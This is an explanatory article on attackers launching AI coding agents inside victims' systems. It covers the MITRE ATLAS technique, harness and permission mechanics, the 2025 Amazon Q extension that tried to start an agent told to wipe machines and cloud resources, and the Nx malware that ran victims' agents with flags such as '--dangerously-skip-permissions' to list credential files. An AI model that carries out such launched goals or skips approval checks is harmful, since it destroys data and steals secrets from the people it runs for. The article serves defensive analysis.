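# AI agents that attackers deploy inside a victim's systems: goals, tool access and unattended operation

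## What it means for an attacker to deploy an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and lets it call tools such as a command line or a file editor. After each call, the program returns the results and asks for the next step, until the model reports that it has finished. Software developers routinely use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on the developer's own computer.

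Attackers can use the same machinery. Someone who can already run code on a victim's computer would traditionally type commands by hand or install a program that contains them. They can now start an agent there instead, write it a goal and let it work out the steps. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques that involve AI systems, has had an entry for this practice since January 2026, under the name "Deploy AI Agent". (The MITRE Corporation is a US non-profit that maintains several such catalogues.)

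### The model, the program around it and the loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to open files or run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model returns a final message.

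Each query includes what came before, so the agent's findings about the machine accumulate in a single text, which has a maximum length. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and instructions from early in the conversation can get lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. This is one way an agent's behaviour can drift from what its operator first asked in a long session.

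In the first query, Codex adds to the user's request a system prompt that sets the model's role and goal, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (a restricted area in which commands run), guidance on when to ask for permission, and the working directory. All of this comes before the request itself. OpenAI supplies a default system prompt, but Codex will read a different file if its configuration names one. Whoever controls the launch can therefore control the instructions that guide the model for the whole session.

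An agent's tool grant, the set of actions it may take, is separate from its instructions. Anthropic's guide to permissions explains that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces what it may do. A system prompt that forbids deleting files does not stop the agent from deleting them if it has a tool that can. Anthropic describes the reach of a command-line tool as "Any command you could run", which in practice means that the agent has the same access as the account that started it, including any saved keys and passwords that the account can read.

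### A harmless request, step by step

Suppose a user starts Claude Code in a cluttered downloads folder and asks it to sort the files by type and remove duplicates. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a session in Manual mode would go roughly like this:

1. The model requests a list of the files. The harness runs the command without asking, because it only reads.
2. The list shows invoices, photographs and installers, so the model requests three new subfolders. This changes the disk. A confirmation prompt appears, and nothing happens until the user answers.
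3. The model requests the moves. The user sees another prompt, unless they have already told the program to stop asking about such commands.
4. The model compares some files with similar names, finds two identical copies and requests the deletion of one. Here the prompt matters most, since the user may not be able to get the file back.
5. The model lists the folder again to check the result and writes a closing message. The loop ends.

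Nobody wrote those commands in advance. Had the first listing shown nothing but photographs, the later steps would have been different.

The prompts also depend on the mode. If the user chooses "accept edits", Claude Code creates folders and moves or deletes files in the working directory without asking. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a second model called a classifier reviews riskier actions in the user's place. By default it blocks Claude Code from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, so it might well stop the deletion in step 4 but allow the moves.

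### What a permission-bypass flag removes

A permission-bypass flag is a documented launch option that makes an agent program act without asking for confirmation. In Claude Code, the flag is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. It lets tool calls run immediately, including writes to files that Claude Code otherwise protects, such as a project's version history, shell startup scripts, and the agent's own configuration.

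The bypass flag matters most in unattended operation, when no human reviews the agent's actions as they happen. If a script starts Claude Code non-interactively without setting a permission mode, current versions begin in Manual mode and deny any call that still needs a person's approval. In the downloads folder, the agent would list the files and get no further. To run the agent unattended, somebody has to decide beforehand how its calls will be approved. A careful operator can pre-approve a few named commands or leave the review to the classifier, whereas the bypass flag approves nearly all calls in advance.

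Even with permission prompts off, the model can still refuse a request, because its safety training is in the model itself and no launch option changes it. Some evidence comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 such scenarios ten times each. With permission prompts off and no additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex. So a model can still resist attacks in this mode, but how well it does so varies greatly by model. These figures apply only partly to an agent that an attacker deploys, because Trajectory Labs tested text that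 arrived from a stranger in the middle of a task. An attacker who launches the agent writes the system prompt, and training teaches models to give that text more weight than almost anything else they read.

The operating system also still enforces the permissions of the account the agent runs under. An agent running as an ordinary user cannot read another user's private files, regardless of its system prompt. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in bypass mode under the root account, which has full privileges, unless it is inside a sandbox it recognises.

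Sandboxes and network rules also stay in place, but their gaps vary by product. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. In Claude Code, a command that fails inside the sandbox can by default run again outside it, and bypass mode approves that second attempt without a prompt, unless an administrator has turned on a stricter setting. A firewall depends less on the agent's settings. If the agent relies on a hosted model and the firewall blocks the connection to it, the agent's loop stops.

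Claude Code keeps a few checks even in bypass mode. Rules that forbid particular commands still apply. An attempt to delete the home directory or the root of the disk still brings up a prompt, and the program denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes, although a separate launch setting can turn this off. Administrators can also disable bypass mode altogether. These checks are specific to Claude Code, so an attacker who brings a different harness gets only the checks that its author wrote.

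### Why vendors offer such a flag

There are legitimate reasons to turn off permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with default prompts, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". An automated pipeline that tests software overnight has nobody to approve actions. Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access, where a mistake cannot damage the host computer.

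The mode is still widely used. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in it. The flag's appearance in a log is therefore weak evidence of an attack on its own. Defenders will usually learn more from what launched the program and what instructions it was given. Anthropic does treat one kind of launch as suspect. In auto mode, its classifier by default blocks an agent from starting another autonomous agent with approvals or isolation switched off.

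Approval prompts may also protect less than they seem to. Users approve 97% of them. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose by approving a dangerous command because they were not working on their own code. Even with a generous allowance for these limitations, relying on a tired user's approval as the last safeguard seems inadequate.

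An attacker dislikes prompts because somebody has to stay connected to answer each one, which takes much of the labour that the agent was supposed to save.

### The ATLAS definition, clause by clause

MITRE created the catalogue entry, AML.T0103, on 28 January 2026 and last revised it on 27 May. Most clauses in its short text correspond to a component described above.

The ATLAS entry describes adversaries who launch AI agents "in the victim's environment" to carry out actions on their behalf. The word "launch" distinguishes this technique from hijacking, in which an attacker diverts an agent that the victim started. ATLAS lists one form of hijacking separately, as AML.T0108, in which prompt injection turns an agent on the victim's system into a command-and-control channel, a means of directing software on compromised machines. The entry's wording doesn't require the attacker to bring the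 software. If the victim had already installed Claude Code and the attacker starts it with a new goal, it counts as a deployed agent. "Environment" also covers more than the victim's computer, since the entry refers to other services and systems that an agent may have permission to reach.

The attacker then writes the agent's first system prompt and chooses which tools it can use. MITRE describes these two steps together as "effectively defining their goals" for the agent. This description conflates the agent's goals, which the prompt sets, with what it can do, which depends on its tools. A defender can often restrict the tools without ever seeing the prompt.

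The MITRE entry then describes agents with "excessive trust permissions" and user interaction disabled. A permission-bypass flag is the clearest example. MITRE writes that this will "ensure" the agents' actions go through, which is too strong because refusals, account permissions and sandboxes can still block them.

The last clause concerns autonomy. The attacker sets the goals, but the agent can make decisions and determine how to reach them. MITRE adds that this "also represents a loss of control for the adversary." The agent may refuse, misread the goal or break something that the attacker wanted intact.

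MITRE rates the technique "Realized". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the three-level evidence scale behind this rating in September 2025. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, which is a rehearsed attack by friendly testers, or in another demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The rating does not indicate how often this has happened or how well it worked. The entry lists no references, so readers cannot tell from it which incident the rating is based on.

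There is even less information on defence. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, has a page for the technique, *Deploy AI Agent*. The page repeats the definition and invites contributions, because nobody has yet linked the technique to the digital artifacts that D3FEND uses to match attacks with defences.

### Scripts, generated commands and agents

A conventional malicious script is a list of commands its author wrote beforehand. The author can test it and know fairly precisely what it will do, and a defender who has captured one copy can often recognise the next. But a script that looks for documents in one folder finds nothing if the victim keeps them in another, unless the author foresaw that and wrote a branch for it. An agent can see that the folder is empty and look elsewhere, but its operator no longer knows in advance which commands it will run.

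Some malware falls between the two because it uses a language model to write its commands but not to decide what happens next. ATLAS catalogues this technique as AML.T0102, "Generate Malicious Commands", and gives the example of LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified in July 2025. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes it as the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack workflow.

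LAMEHUG reached Ukrainian government bodies as an email attachment that appeared to come from a ministry. Once a victim opened it, the program queried Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model on the hosting service Hugging Face, and received one-line Windows commands. It ran them to gather details of the hardware, running processes and network connections. It also searched the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders for office files, text files and PDFs, and sent what it found to the attackers' servers. According to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the Ukrainian agency SSSCIP, the agency's CERT-UA team linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

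LAMEHUG does not count as an agent because its model worked from fixed descriptions that the developers had written into the program, according to the text of CERT-UA's alert quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The developers had already decided what to collect and from where, and the model translated those decisions into Windows commands. None of these accounts describes the program returning a command's output to the model so that it could choose another step.

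MITRE argues that this technique generally helps attackers because freshly generated commands have no constant signature for defenders to match and can adapt to different environments. LAMEHUG may have gained the first advantage, but the second looks slight, since an ordinary script could have gathered the same system details and copied the same three folders. The technique also made the malware depend on an outside service that could revoke its credentials. The security company Cato Networks, whose analysis is listed in the AI Incident Database, counted about 270 Hugging Face access tokens used by the attackers.

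Checking whether the result of one action goes back to the model and shapes the next is more useful than relying on the label "AI-powered malware", which news coverage often applies to both LAMEHUG and deployed agents.

### Three questions for every case

Incidents that sound alike can differ in who was in charge, which defences applied and who could have stopped them. Three questions bring out most of the differences:

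1. Who launched the agent?
2. Where did it run?
3. Whose model and credentials did it use?

Whether an attacker has deployed an agent or hijacked one depends on who launched it. If the attacker's code starts a new session with the attacker's goal, the attacker has deployed the agent, even if the developer installed the program and used it that morning. Advice about what a developer's agent should read or trust does little against a session that the developer never opened.

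An agent's location is where its harness runs and carries out tool calls, which might be the victim's laptop, a server in the victim's cloud account or a machine the attacker rents. The location determines which account permissions, sandbox and firewall constrain the agent, and who holds the logs afterwards. The ATLAS definition covers only agents that the attacker launches in the victim's environment, so it excludes an agent that breaks into the victim's network from the attacker's own server, even though that agent may do just as much harm.

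The model often runs on a different machine from the agent program. Codex, for example, can send its queries to any service that supports the right interface, as Bolin explains, so finding a particular agent program on a machine does not show which company's model it used. If the attacker uses the victim's subscription, the victim pays and the traffic may look like ordinary work. Security researchers call the use of someone else's model service or stolen model credentials LLMjacking. If the attacker opens an account with a provider, the provider can see the requests and close the account. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware, there may be no provider that can see the requests or cut off access.

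## The Amazon Q extension, July 2025: an agent told to wipe the machine

On 17 July 2025 Amazon released a version of its AI coding assistant that contained code from an outsider. When a user opened their editor, the code tried to start an AI agent on their computer and instruct it to delete their files and cloud resources. The launch failed, and Amazon says no customer lost anything. MITRE catalogues the incident as AML.CS0047 and links it to the "Deploy AI Agent" technique. It added the case on 30 January 2026, two days after adding the technique.

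This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust and install. It used the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

### How the code got in

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, keeps the extension's source code in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, automatically built the software from these proposals, using an access token for the repository. AWS (2025) explained in *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* that code inside a pull request could extract this token from the build environment's memory. An attacker had extracted tokens this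 way for two AWS repositories, including the one for the Q extension.

The token allowed its holder to change the code. Read access alone would have been of little use, since the code was public. AWS described the token as "inappropriately scoped" in bulletin AWS-2025-015, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025).

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, reconstructed the next steps from a public archive of GitHub activity. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* gives these times, all in UTC:

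- **13 July, 07:52.** A GitHub user called lkmanka58 posts a complaint that Amazon Q is deceptive and useless.
- **13 July, 20:10.** The same account commits a file containing the agent's instructions and the code to launch it.
- **13 July, 20:30.** The account changes the packaging script so that production builds of the extension include that file.
- **17 July, 20:29.** Amazon releases version 1.84.0 with the change in it.
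- **18 July, 23:21.** A pull request with three reviewers, more than usual for this repository, removes the packaging change.
- **19 July, 03:58.** Amazon releases version 1.85.0.
- **23 July, 14:02.** The news site 404 Media breaks the story. AWS publishes its bulletin later that day.

Other accounts date the fix later. In *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, Toulas (2025) reports that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that version 1.85.0 followed a day later. MITRE says only that Amazon had published it by 25 July. The GitHub timestamps are better evidence than either account. They also bear on Amazon's conduct, because AWS says it released 1.85.0 after learning of the problem. If it did so on 19 July, AWS knew for at least four days before it told its users.

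The timestamps also show that 1.84.0 was the newest version for about 31 hours. Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious extensions, gives "five whole days" in its analysis, *Amazon's AI assistant almost nuked a million developers' production environments*, but it counts from the commit on 13 July, when no user had yet received the code. Copies already installed kept the code until their owners updated.

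The theft of the token is the least documented step. The hacker told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request in late June from "a random account with no existing access" and received administrator credentials. Bargury found no activity by lkmanka58 in the repository that month and no deleted pull requests from June (mbgsec 2025, Bargury's blog). The hacker may have used another account or misremembered the date. Bargury asked AWS to publish the pull requests used to steal the token, one of the questions collected in The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*.

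In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that researchers had found a different CodeBuild misconfiguration in four more of AWS's public repositories. This misconfiguration could also have let an outsider introduce code.

### A goal, a set of tools and nobody to ask

The attacker wrote the instructions as a single paragraph of plain English. It told the model that it was an agent able to use files and a command line, and that its goal was to return the computer to something close to its factory condition and delete the user's cloud resources. The agent was to start in a named folder, record the deletions, and keep working until it had finished.

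JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes how the code added to the extension called Amazon's Q command-line tool, a separate program that lets developers work with a model from a terminal. The attacker therefore did not need to supply a model, a harness or an account with an AI provider. The agent would have run on the developer's machine, through the developer's own installation of Q, and used whatever AWS credentials the developer had saved there.

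The launch used two documented flags. `--no-interactive` runs the program without a conversation, and `--trust-all-tools` lets the model use any tool without confirmation, according to *CLI commands*, AWS's documentation for a related tool, Kiro. According to Q's help text, which the GitHub user jsamuel1 copied into *Update script for latest q cli releases*, a non-interactive run will fail if it needs permission to use a tool and the user hasn't also set `--trust-all-tools`, so an attacker who wanted an unattended agent needed both flags.

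This matches the ATLAS definition on nearly every point. One difference is that the definition refers to an initial system prompt, whereas the attacker's text went into the input that the help text describes as the first question to ask. The text read like a system prompt, but any standing instructions that Amazon gives Q would presumably still have applied and might have affected whether the model complied.

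### What the attacker left for the agent to work out

The attacker could not know what was on each developer's computer. The instructions left the agent to find out which folders held the user's work, which AWS profiles (saved sets of login details) existed, and what each profile could reach. The agent would then have had to choose the order of deletions and how to handle failed commands. The attacker gave a few examples of cloud deletions and pointed the agent to Amazon's documentation for the rest. The goal was a nearly factory-fresh machine, but the instructions did not define what that machine should still contain.

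The attacker probably gained very little by using an agent to delete local files. A script can easily delete a home directory, and it would not refuse, as an agent might. An agent is more useful for deleting cloud resources, because every account is arranged differently and deletions often fail until other resources have been removed. Koi notes that a conventional malicious extension might steal AWS credentials and send them to its author, while this agent would have used them immediately. That would be faster, although an ordinary program could also use credentials where it finds them.

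Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the security company Chainguard, went further and told The Stack that "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." This seems right about the break-in. The stolen token would have let the attacker ship any code, and Bargury pointed out that the attacker could have put a backdoor on every developer's machine. But Moore leaves out what was new about the payload, which used a general-purpose tool for running commands that Amazon had put on its customers' computers. The attacker needed only a paragraph of English to direct that tool at their files.

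### Why a destructive goal needs no return channel

The instructions in the Q extension gave the agent no server to report to and no address for sending data. The agent was to keep its record of deletions in a temporary folder on the victim's disk. An attacker who only wants to destroy things doesn't need to get data out, as a thief does, or contact the victim, as an extortionist does, because the harm is complete once the agent has deleted the files.

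Defenders often catch intruders by looking for connections to unfamiliar servers. An agent running through Q would have made none, because it would have contacted Amazon's model service and Amazon's cloud, just as the developer's normal work did. Investigators would also have had no command-and-control server to seize or trace.

The arrangement also has drawbacks for the attacker. With no connection to the agent, they cannot learn whether it worked, correct it if it misunderstands the goal, or call it off. They also depend on the company that runs the model. Amazon could in principle have recognised the identical opening request arriving from many customers and blocked it for all of them at once. This is not possible with a wiper that carries its own commands.

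Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, disputed Amazon's assurance that the incident had affected no customers. He argued that if the only record of the deletions was on the machine the agent was erasing, Amazon could not know that nothing had happened. This was a fair objection to the company's first statements, which gave no reason for the assurance. It is weaker against AWS's later explanation, which is based on the code itself rather than on reports from customers.

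### Why nothing was destroyed

AWS's explanation changed over three days. In the first version of its bulletin, on 23 July, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved code modification and that the issue had not affected any end users. A reader could have concluded that the code never left the repository. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reported a later version in which AWS blamed improper formatting. By 25 July AWS had acknowledged distributing the malicious code with the extension, and said that the code "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error".

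Toulas nevertheless mentions that some people reported seeing the code run, and The Stack says the faulty prompt was visible executing on customers' machines. The flaw's entry in the public CVE register of software vulnerabilities largely resolves the conflict. INCIBE's copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), says the injected code runs when the extension starts, but a syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the Q command-line tool. On this account, users could well have seen the attacker's code start and fail, but no agent ever began work.

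The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.1 out of 10 on the current scale. The score looks low for an attempt to wipe developers' computers because it applies to the code Amazon shipped, which the entry calls "inert". A version without the error would have been far more serious.

### The hacker's account

The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" and could have done much more damage with their access (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). They said they had planted a wiper "designed to be defective" to see whether Amazon would admit to its poor security.

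The hacker and AWS agree that the code could not have worked, but AWS has not endorsed the hacker's explanation. AWS reported a syntax error in its bulletin but did not say whether the attacker put it there on purpose. The Stack calls the error "likely intentional".

Some evidence supports that reading. Bargury considers the attacker sophisticated: they studied the build scripts, reused the description of a harmless commit and kept the instructions separate from the change that fetched them. Someone that careful might be expected to test a one-line launch command. They also chose not to plant a backdoor, which would have been quieter and more profitable. But skilled programmers often make syntax errors, and anyone caught planting a wiper has an obvious reason to claim afterwards that it was a dud. The angry complaint on the morning of the attack fits a protest and a real attempt at sabotage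 equally well. The error seems somewhat more likely to have been deliberate than accidental, but the evidence is thin, and users who received the code had no way to know.

If it was a test of Amazon's candour, McLaughlin, reporting for The Information, judged that AWS had failed it.

### Shipped to users, but never tried

MITRE breaks the case into seven steps. In the first four, the attacker wrote the prompt, obtained the token and committed the code, and users then ran the compromised extension. AWS's statements support MITRE's account of the token, the commit and the release, and the code is still in the repository's history. In the fifth step, the extension tried to deploy the agent but failed. The last two steps are the agent receiving its instructions and deleting the victim's files and cloud resources. MITRE describes the deletion as though it had happened, although its summary of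 the case quotes AWS's finding that the code failed.

This case supports the technique's "Realized" rating in the sense that a real attacker tried to deploy an agent through software that reached users. It does not prove that a deployed agent has succeeded.

Nobody knows whether the model behind Q would have complied. It might have refused, because the request was openly destructive and came with no innocent explanation. But developers also have legitimate reasons to ask for files to be cleared out and cloud servers shut down, and this request would have appeared to come from the user. Nobody seems to have published a test of the prompt on the model Q used at the time. The attack on the Nx packages a month later provides some evidence of how models respond to such requests.

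The likely extent of the damage is just as uncertain, because Amazon has not published how many of the extension's almost one million installations received version 1.84.0. Visual Studio Code updates extensions in the background, so the number may have been large even in 31 hours. But the agent could have harmed only users who also had the Q command-line tool, and each user's permissions would have limited what it could do. A developer whose saved credentials could only read cloud data might have lost a home directory but no servers, while one with administrator credentials for a company's live systems could have lost far more.

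The agent might also have stopped early. The instructions told it to continue until everything was gone, but the help text describes a non-interactive run as printing the model's first response, which suggests the whole job had to fit into one turn. If the model had ended that turn before finishing, nobody would have been there to tell it to continue.

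## The Nx packages, August 2025: malware that ran the victims' coding agents

On 26 August 2025, forty days after Amazon released its compromised extension, another attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a free tool that JavaScript developers use to build and test large projects. The malware stole access tokens and passwords from developers' machines. It also launched any coding agents it found there to list files that might hold more secrets. It then uploaded the stolen data and the agents' output to public pages, so researchers could count how often the agents had completed the task.

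Most accounts call the attack "s1ngularity", after the names of those pages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the malware QUIETVAULT and lists it as "observed in operations", the same status it gives LAMEHUG.

### How the malicious versions reached developers

The Nx team distributes its packages through npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. *S1ngularity*, the team's post-mortem (Strumpflohner, 2025), reports about six million installations a week.

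The break-in began with a GitHub workflow that the Nx team added on 21 August to check the titles of pull requests. The workflow inserted each title into a shell command, so anyone could run commands on the project's build system by writing them into a title. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package Security* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude Code generated the flawed workflow. Someone pointed out the problem on X the same evening, and the team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day.

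Older branches still contained it. *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces the team's security advisory, which gives a probable account of the attack. On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request against an outdated branch, and the old workflow ran with a token that could change the repository. The attacker used it to start the project's publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent Nx's npm publishing token to an outside address.

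The first malicious versions appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Within about two hours the attacker had published 19 versions of eight packages. npm removed most of them at 02:44 on 27 August, a little over four hours after the first appeared, but two minor packages stayed up until 10:20. Snyk puts the attack's duration at five hours and twenty minutes, measured until the Nx team revoked the compromised access. The malicious versions lacked the signed record of origin that recent genuine releases carried, but npm lets people install packages without one.

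The attacker put the malware in a script that npm runs as soon as someone installs the package, so developers did not have to run Nx or even know that they had it. Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code, installed the newest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware. Some victims had no projects that used Nx. The malware quit immediately on Windows. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, found that 85% of the infected systems it analysed ran macOS.

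### What the fixed code took and what it left to the agents

Conventional code did most of the stealing. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) explains that this code copied the machine's environment variables, which often hold keys and passwords. It also obtained the user's GitHub token from GitHub's command-line tool and read the configuration file where npm keeps its own tokens. It then sabotaged the machine by adding a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a terminal opens, which made the infection much easier to notice.

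The agents' only job was to search the disk and write a list of file paths to a text file in a temporary folder. The fixed code then read every file on the list and added the contents to the stolen data. It created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded everything there, including any text the agents had printed. Without a GitHub token, it could not upload the data, which stayed on the machine.

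The malware checked for three agent programs and launched those it found, each with its documented permission-bypass flag:

- **Claude Code**: `--dangerously-skip-permissions`
- **Gemini CLI**, Google's command-line coding agent: `--yolo`
- **Amazon Q**: `--trust-all-tools`, together with `--no-interactive`

With the work divided this way, no agent had to send anything out or handle a stolen token. The model received only the request for a list, so it had to accept or refuse that request without information about the rest of the theft.

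The attacker kept changing the agents' task. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) examined 11 of the 19 malicious versions and found at least four sets of instructions, the last published about two hours after the first. McCarty, head of research at the security company Safety, concludes that the attacker had done little testing beforehand and was experimenting on live victims. The public uploads would have made this easy, since anyone could download them and read the agents' replies. Gooding and colleagues also found that some versions allowed the agents ten times as much running time and output as others, perhaps because earlier runs had been cut short.

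### The attacker's agent on the victim's account

The agents in this attack were deployed by the malware, which started a new process and supplied the whole task, even though the victim had installed the program, logged in to it and would pay for its use. This unauthorized use of the victim's account also made each launch a small act of LLMjacking. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, describes the malware as "coercing" AI assistants, which makes the attack sound more like a hijacking than a deployment.

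As in the Amazon Q attack, using the victim's software saved the attacker from needing an account with an AI company. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), based on an interview with McCarty, compares this approach to "living off the land", the practice of attacking a computer with trusted tools that are already on it. (Okta's account dates the attack to mid-September and blames phishing, but the Nx advisory contradicts it on both points.)

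Relying on the victims' agents meant that the attacker could not choose the model, the version of the program or its settings. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, is the most detailed published account of how the agents performed. It draws on the uploaded results and describes launches that failed because the victim had run out of credit, a login did not work or an add-on was misconfigured. In some cases Claude Code required a person to approve the use of the bypass flag itself, and nobody was there to do so.

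Later npm malware has used the victim's agent software in other ways. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes packages that add a hook to Claude Code's settings. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. The attacker's command then runs inside sessions that the developer opens, so the attacker has tampered with the developer's agent rather than deployed one. The hook can remain after the developer removes the package.

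Two packages that OSV listed in August 2026 are closer to the Nx attack, except that they allow continuing control from outside. *Malicious code in @cliphijack/santaclaude (npm)* (OSV, 2026) describes a package that lets a remote server open new Claude Code sessions on the user's machine, by default with the bypass flag. *Malicious code in claude-remote-agent (npm)* (OSV, 2026) describes one that connects the local Claude program to a fixed server and passes on what the server sends. OSV labels both as malicious, but a tool for controlling one's own agent from a phone would work in much the same way, and the entries do not establish what the developers intended.

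### How often the agents worked

GitHub disabled the public repositories at about 09:00 UTC on 27 August, roughly eight hours after they began to appear. Wiz and GitGuardian had each obtained large numbers of the uploads. Wiz had data on more than 1,000 of the 1,700 or more users whose secrets leaked. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 1,079 repositories. Their main results have different denominators:

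| Finding | Source | Share | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one AI tool installed | Wiz | about 50% | all victims, judged from the sample of 1,000+ |
| At least one AI tool installed | GitGuardian | 33% | compromised systems |
| Model refused | Wiz | almost 25% | interactions with Claude (number not given) |
| Folder restrictions blocked the search | Wiz | almost 25% | interactions with Gemini (number not given) |
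| Agent wrote the file list | GitGuardian | 26% (95) | 366 systems where the malware targeted an AI tool |
| Agent part succeeded in getting data out | Wiz | under 25% | "cases" (not defined) |

The 366 targeted systems in GitGuardian's data are about a third of the 1,079 compromised systems, which matches its figure for the share that had an AI tool. If 95 of the 366 produced a list, the agents completed their task on roughly 9% of all the compromised systems.

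Wiz's "under a quarter" seems to be a share of its whole sample, including the half with no AI tool. Wiz also reports that files leaked in 250 cases involving 225 users, some of whom had run the malware more than once, and 250 is already under a quarter of a sample of more than 1,000. Multiplying the quarter by a half in the same way, which would give about an eighth, would therefore probably count the missing tools twice. On this reading, the agents got some files out for around half of the victims who had a tool, about twice the success rate that GitGuardian found.

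The two companies' results disagree, although both contain a figure close to 25%. GitGuardian published its count on 28 August, two days after the attack began, while Wiz had longer to collect and examine the uploads. That may explain part of the gap, but neither company describes its method in enough detail to confirm this. Together, the results suggest that the agents produced a list on between a tenth and a quarter of the machines in these samples.

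Both samples also leave out machines from which the malware could not upload. Developers who use GitHub's command-line tool may be more likely to have a command-line coding agent too. If so, AI tools were less common on infected machines overall than on those that Wiz and GitGuardian could see.

An agent could also produce a list without finding anything useful. Wiz found that in many cases the agent had searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. npm runs an installation script from inside the package's folder, so the agents started there, and many apparently looked no further. Wiz had earlier reported in *s1ngularity* (2025) that the AI activity succeeded "in hundreds of cases". This is consistent with the later count of 250, but it doesn't show how little many of those cases yielded.

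The Nx advisory told users to look for the file list in the temporary folder and to treat its presence as proof of infection. That test is sound, but a missing list does not show that a machine escaped infection. According to GitGuardian's figures, most of the machines with an AI tool never had the list, and the malware's fixed code still collected their tokens.

### Refusal as an accidental brake

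Some agents failed because the model refused. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of its interactions, that Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and that Gemini refused less often. According to GitGuardian, the model explicitly declined in some replies to carry out what looked like credential harvesting. The Amazon Q incident had left open whether a model would go along with an attacker who appears to be the user. In August 2025 models usually did, at least when asked to list files, though they might have responded differently to a request to delete everything.

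McCarty later ran the four sets of instructions on a sandboxed Mac, using Claude Code and Gemini CLI with their bypass flags. Gemini carried out one set every time, while Claude always refused it. With another set, Claude succeeded every time and Gemini about half the time. Results also varied between runs of the same model with the same text. In one series of ten runs, Claude produced a useful list twice.

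These tests are small, and McCarty's success rates do not separate refusals from other failures. McCarty ran most of the tests from an empty folder, so an agent that searched only that folder found nothing. McCarty attributes this to the program's sandbox and in places discusses it as a failure or success of security guardrails, although searching too narrowly is not a refusal. In several Gemini runs, the model did not refuse the task, but the program blocked its file tools from writing outside the starting folder, even with `--yolo` set.

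GitGuardian suggests that refusals "may represent an unintentional but valuable security control", and they did reduce what the attacker got. But defenders can't rely on them, because one model refused only about a quarter of the time, another refused less often, and the same model may respond differently on the next attempt. Both models have since been replaced, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to what current models would do.

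The refusals also did not alert the victims. In an ordinary session, the developer sees when a model declines a request, but here the malware had started the session, so the reply went to the malware. Even if a model correctly identified an attempt to steal credentials, the machine's owner would not know unless they later found the reply in a public repository under their own name. A refusal also did not stop the malware's fixed code from uploading the tokens it had already taken.

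### What the agents added

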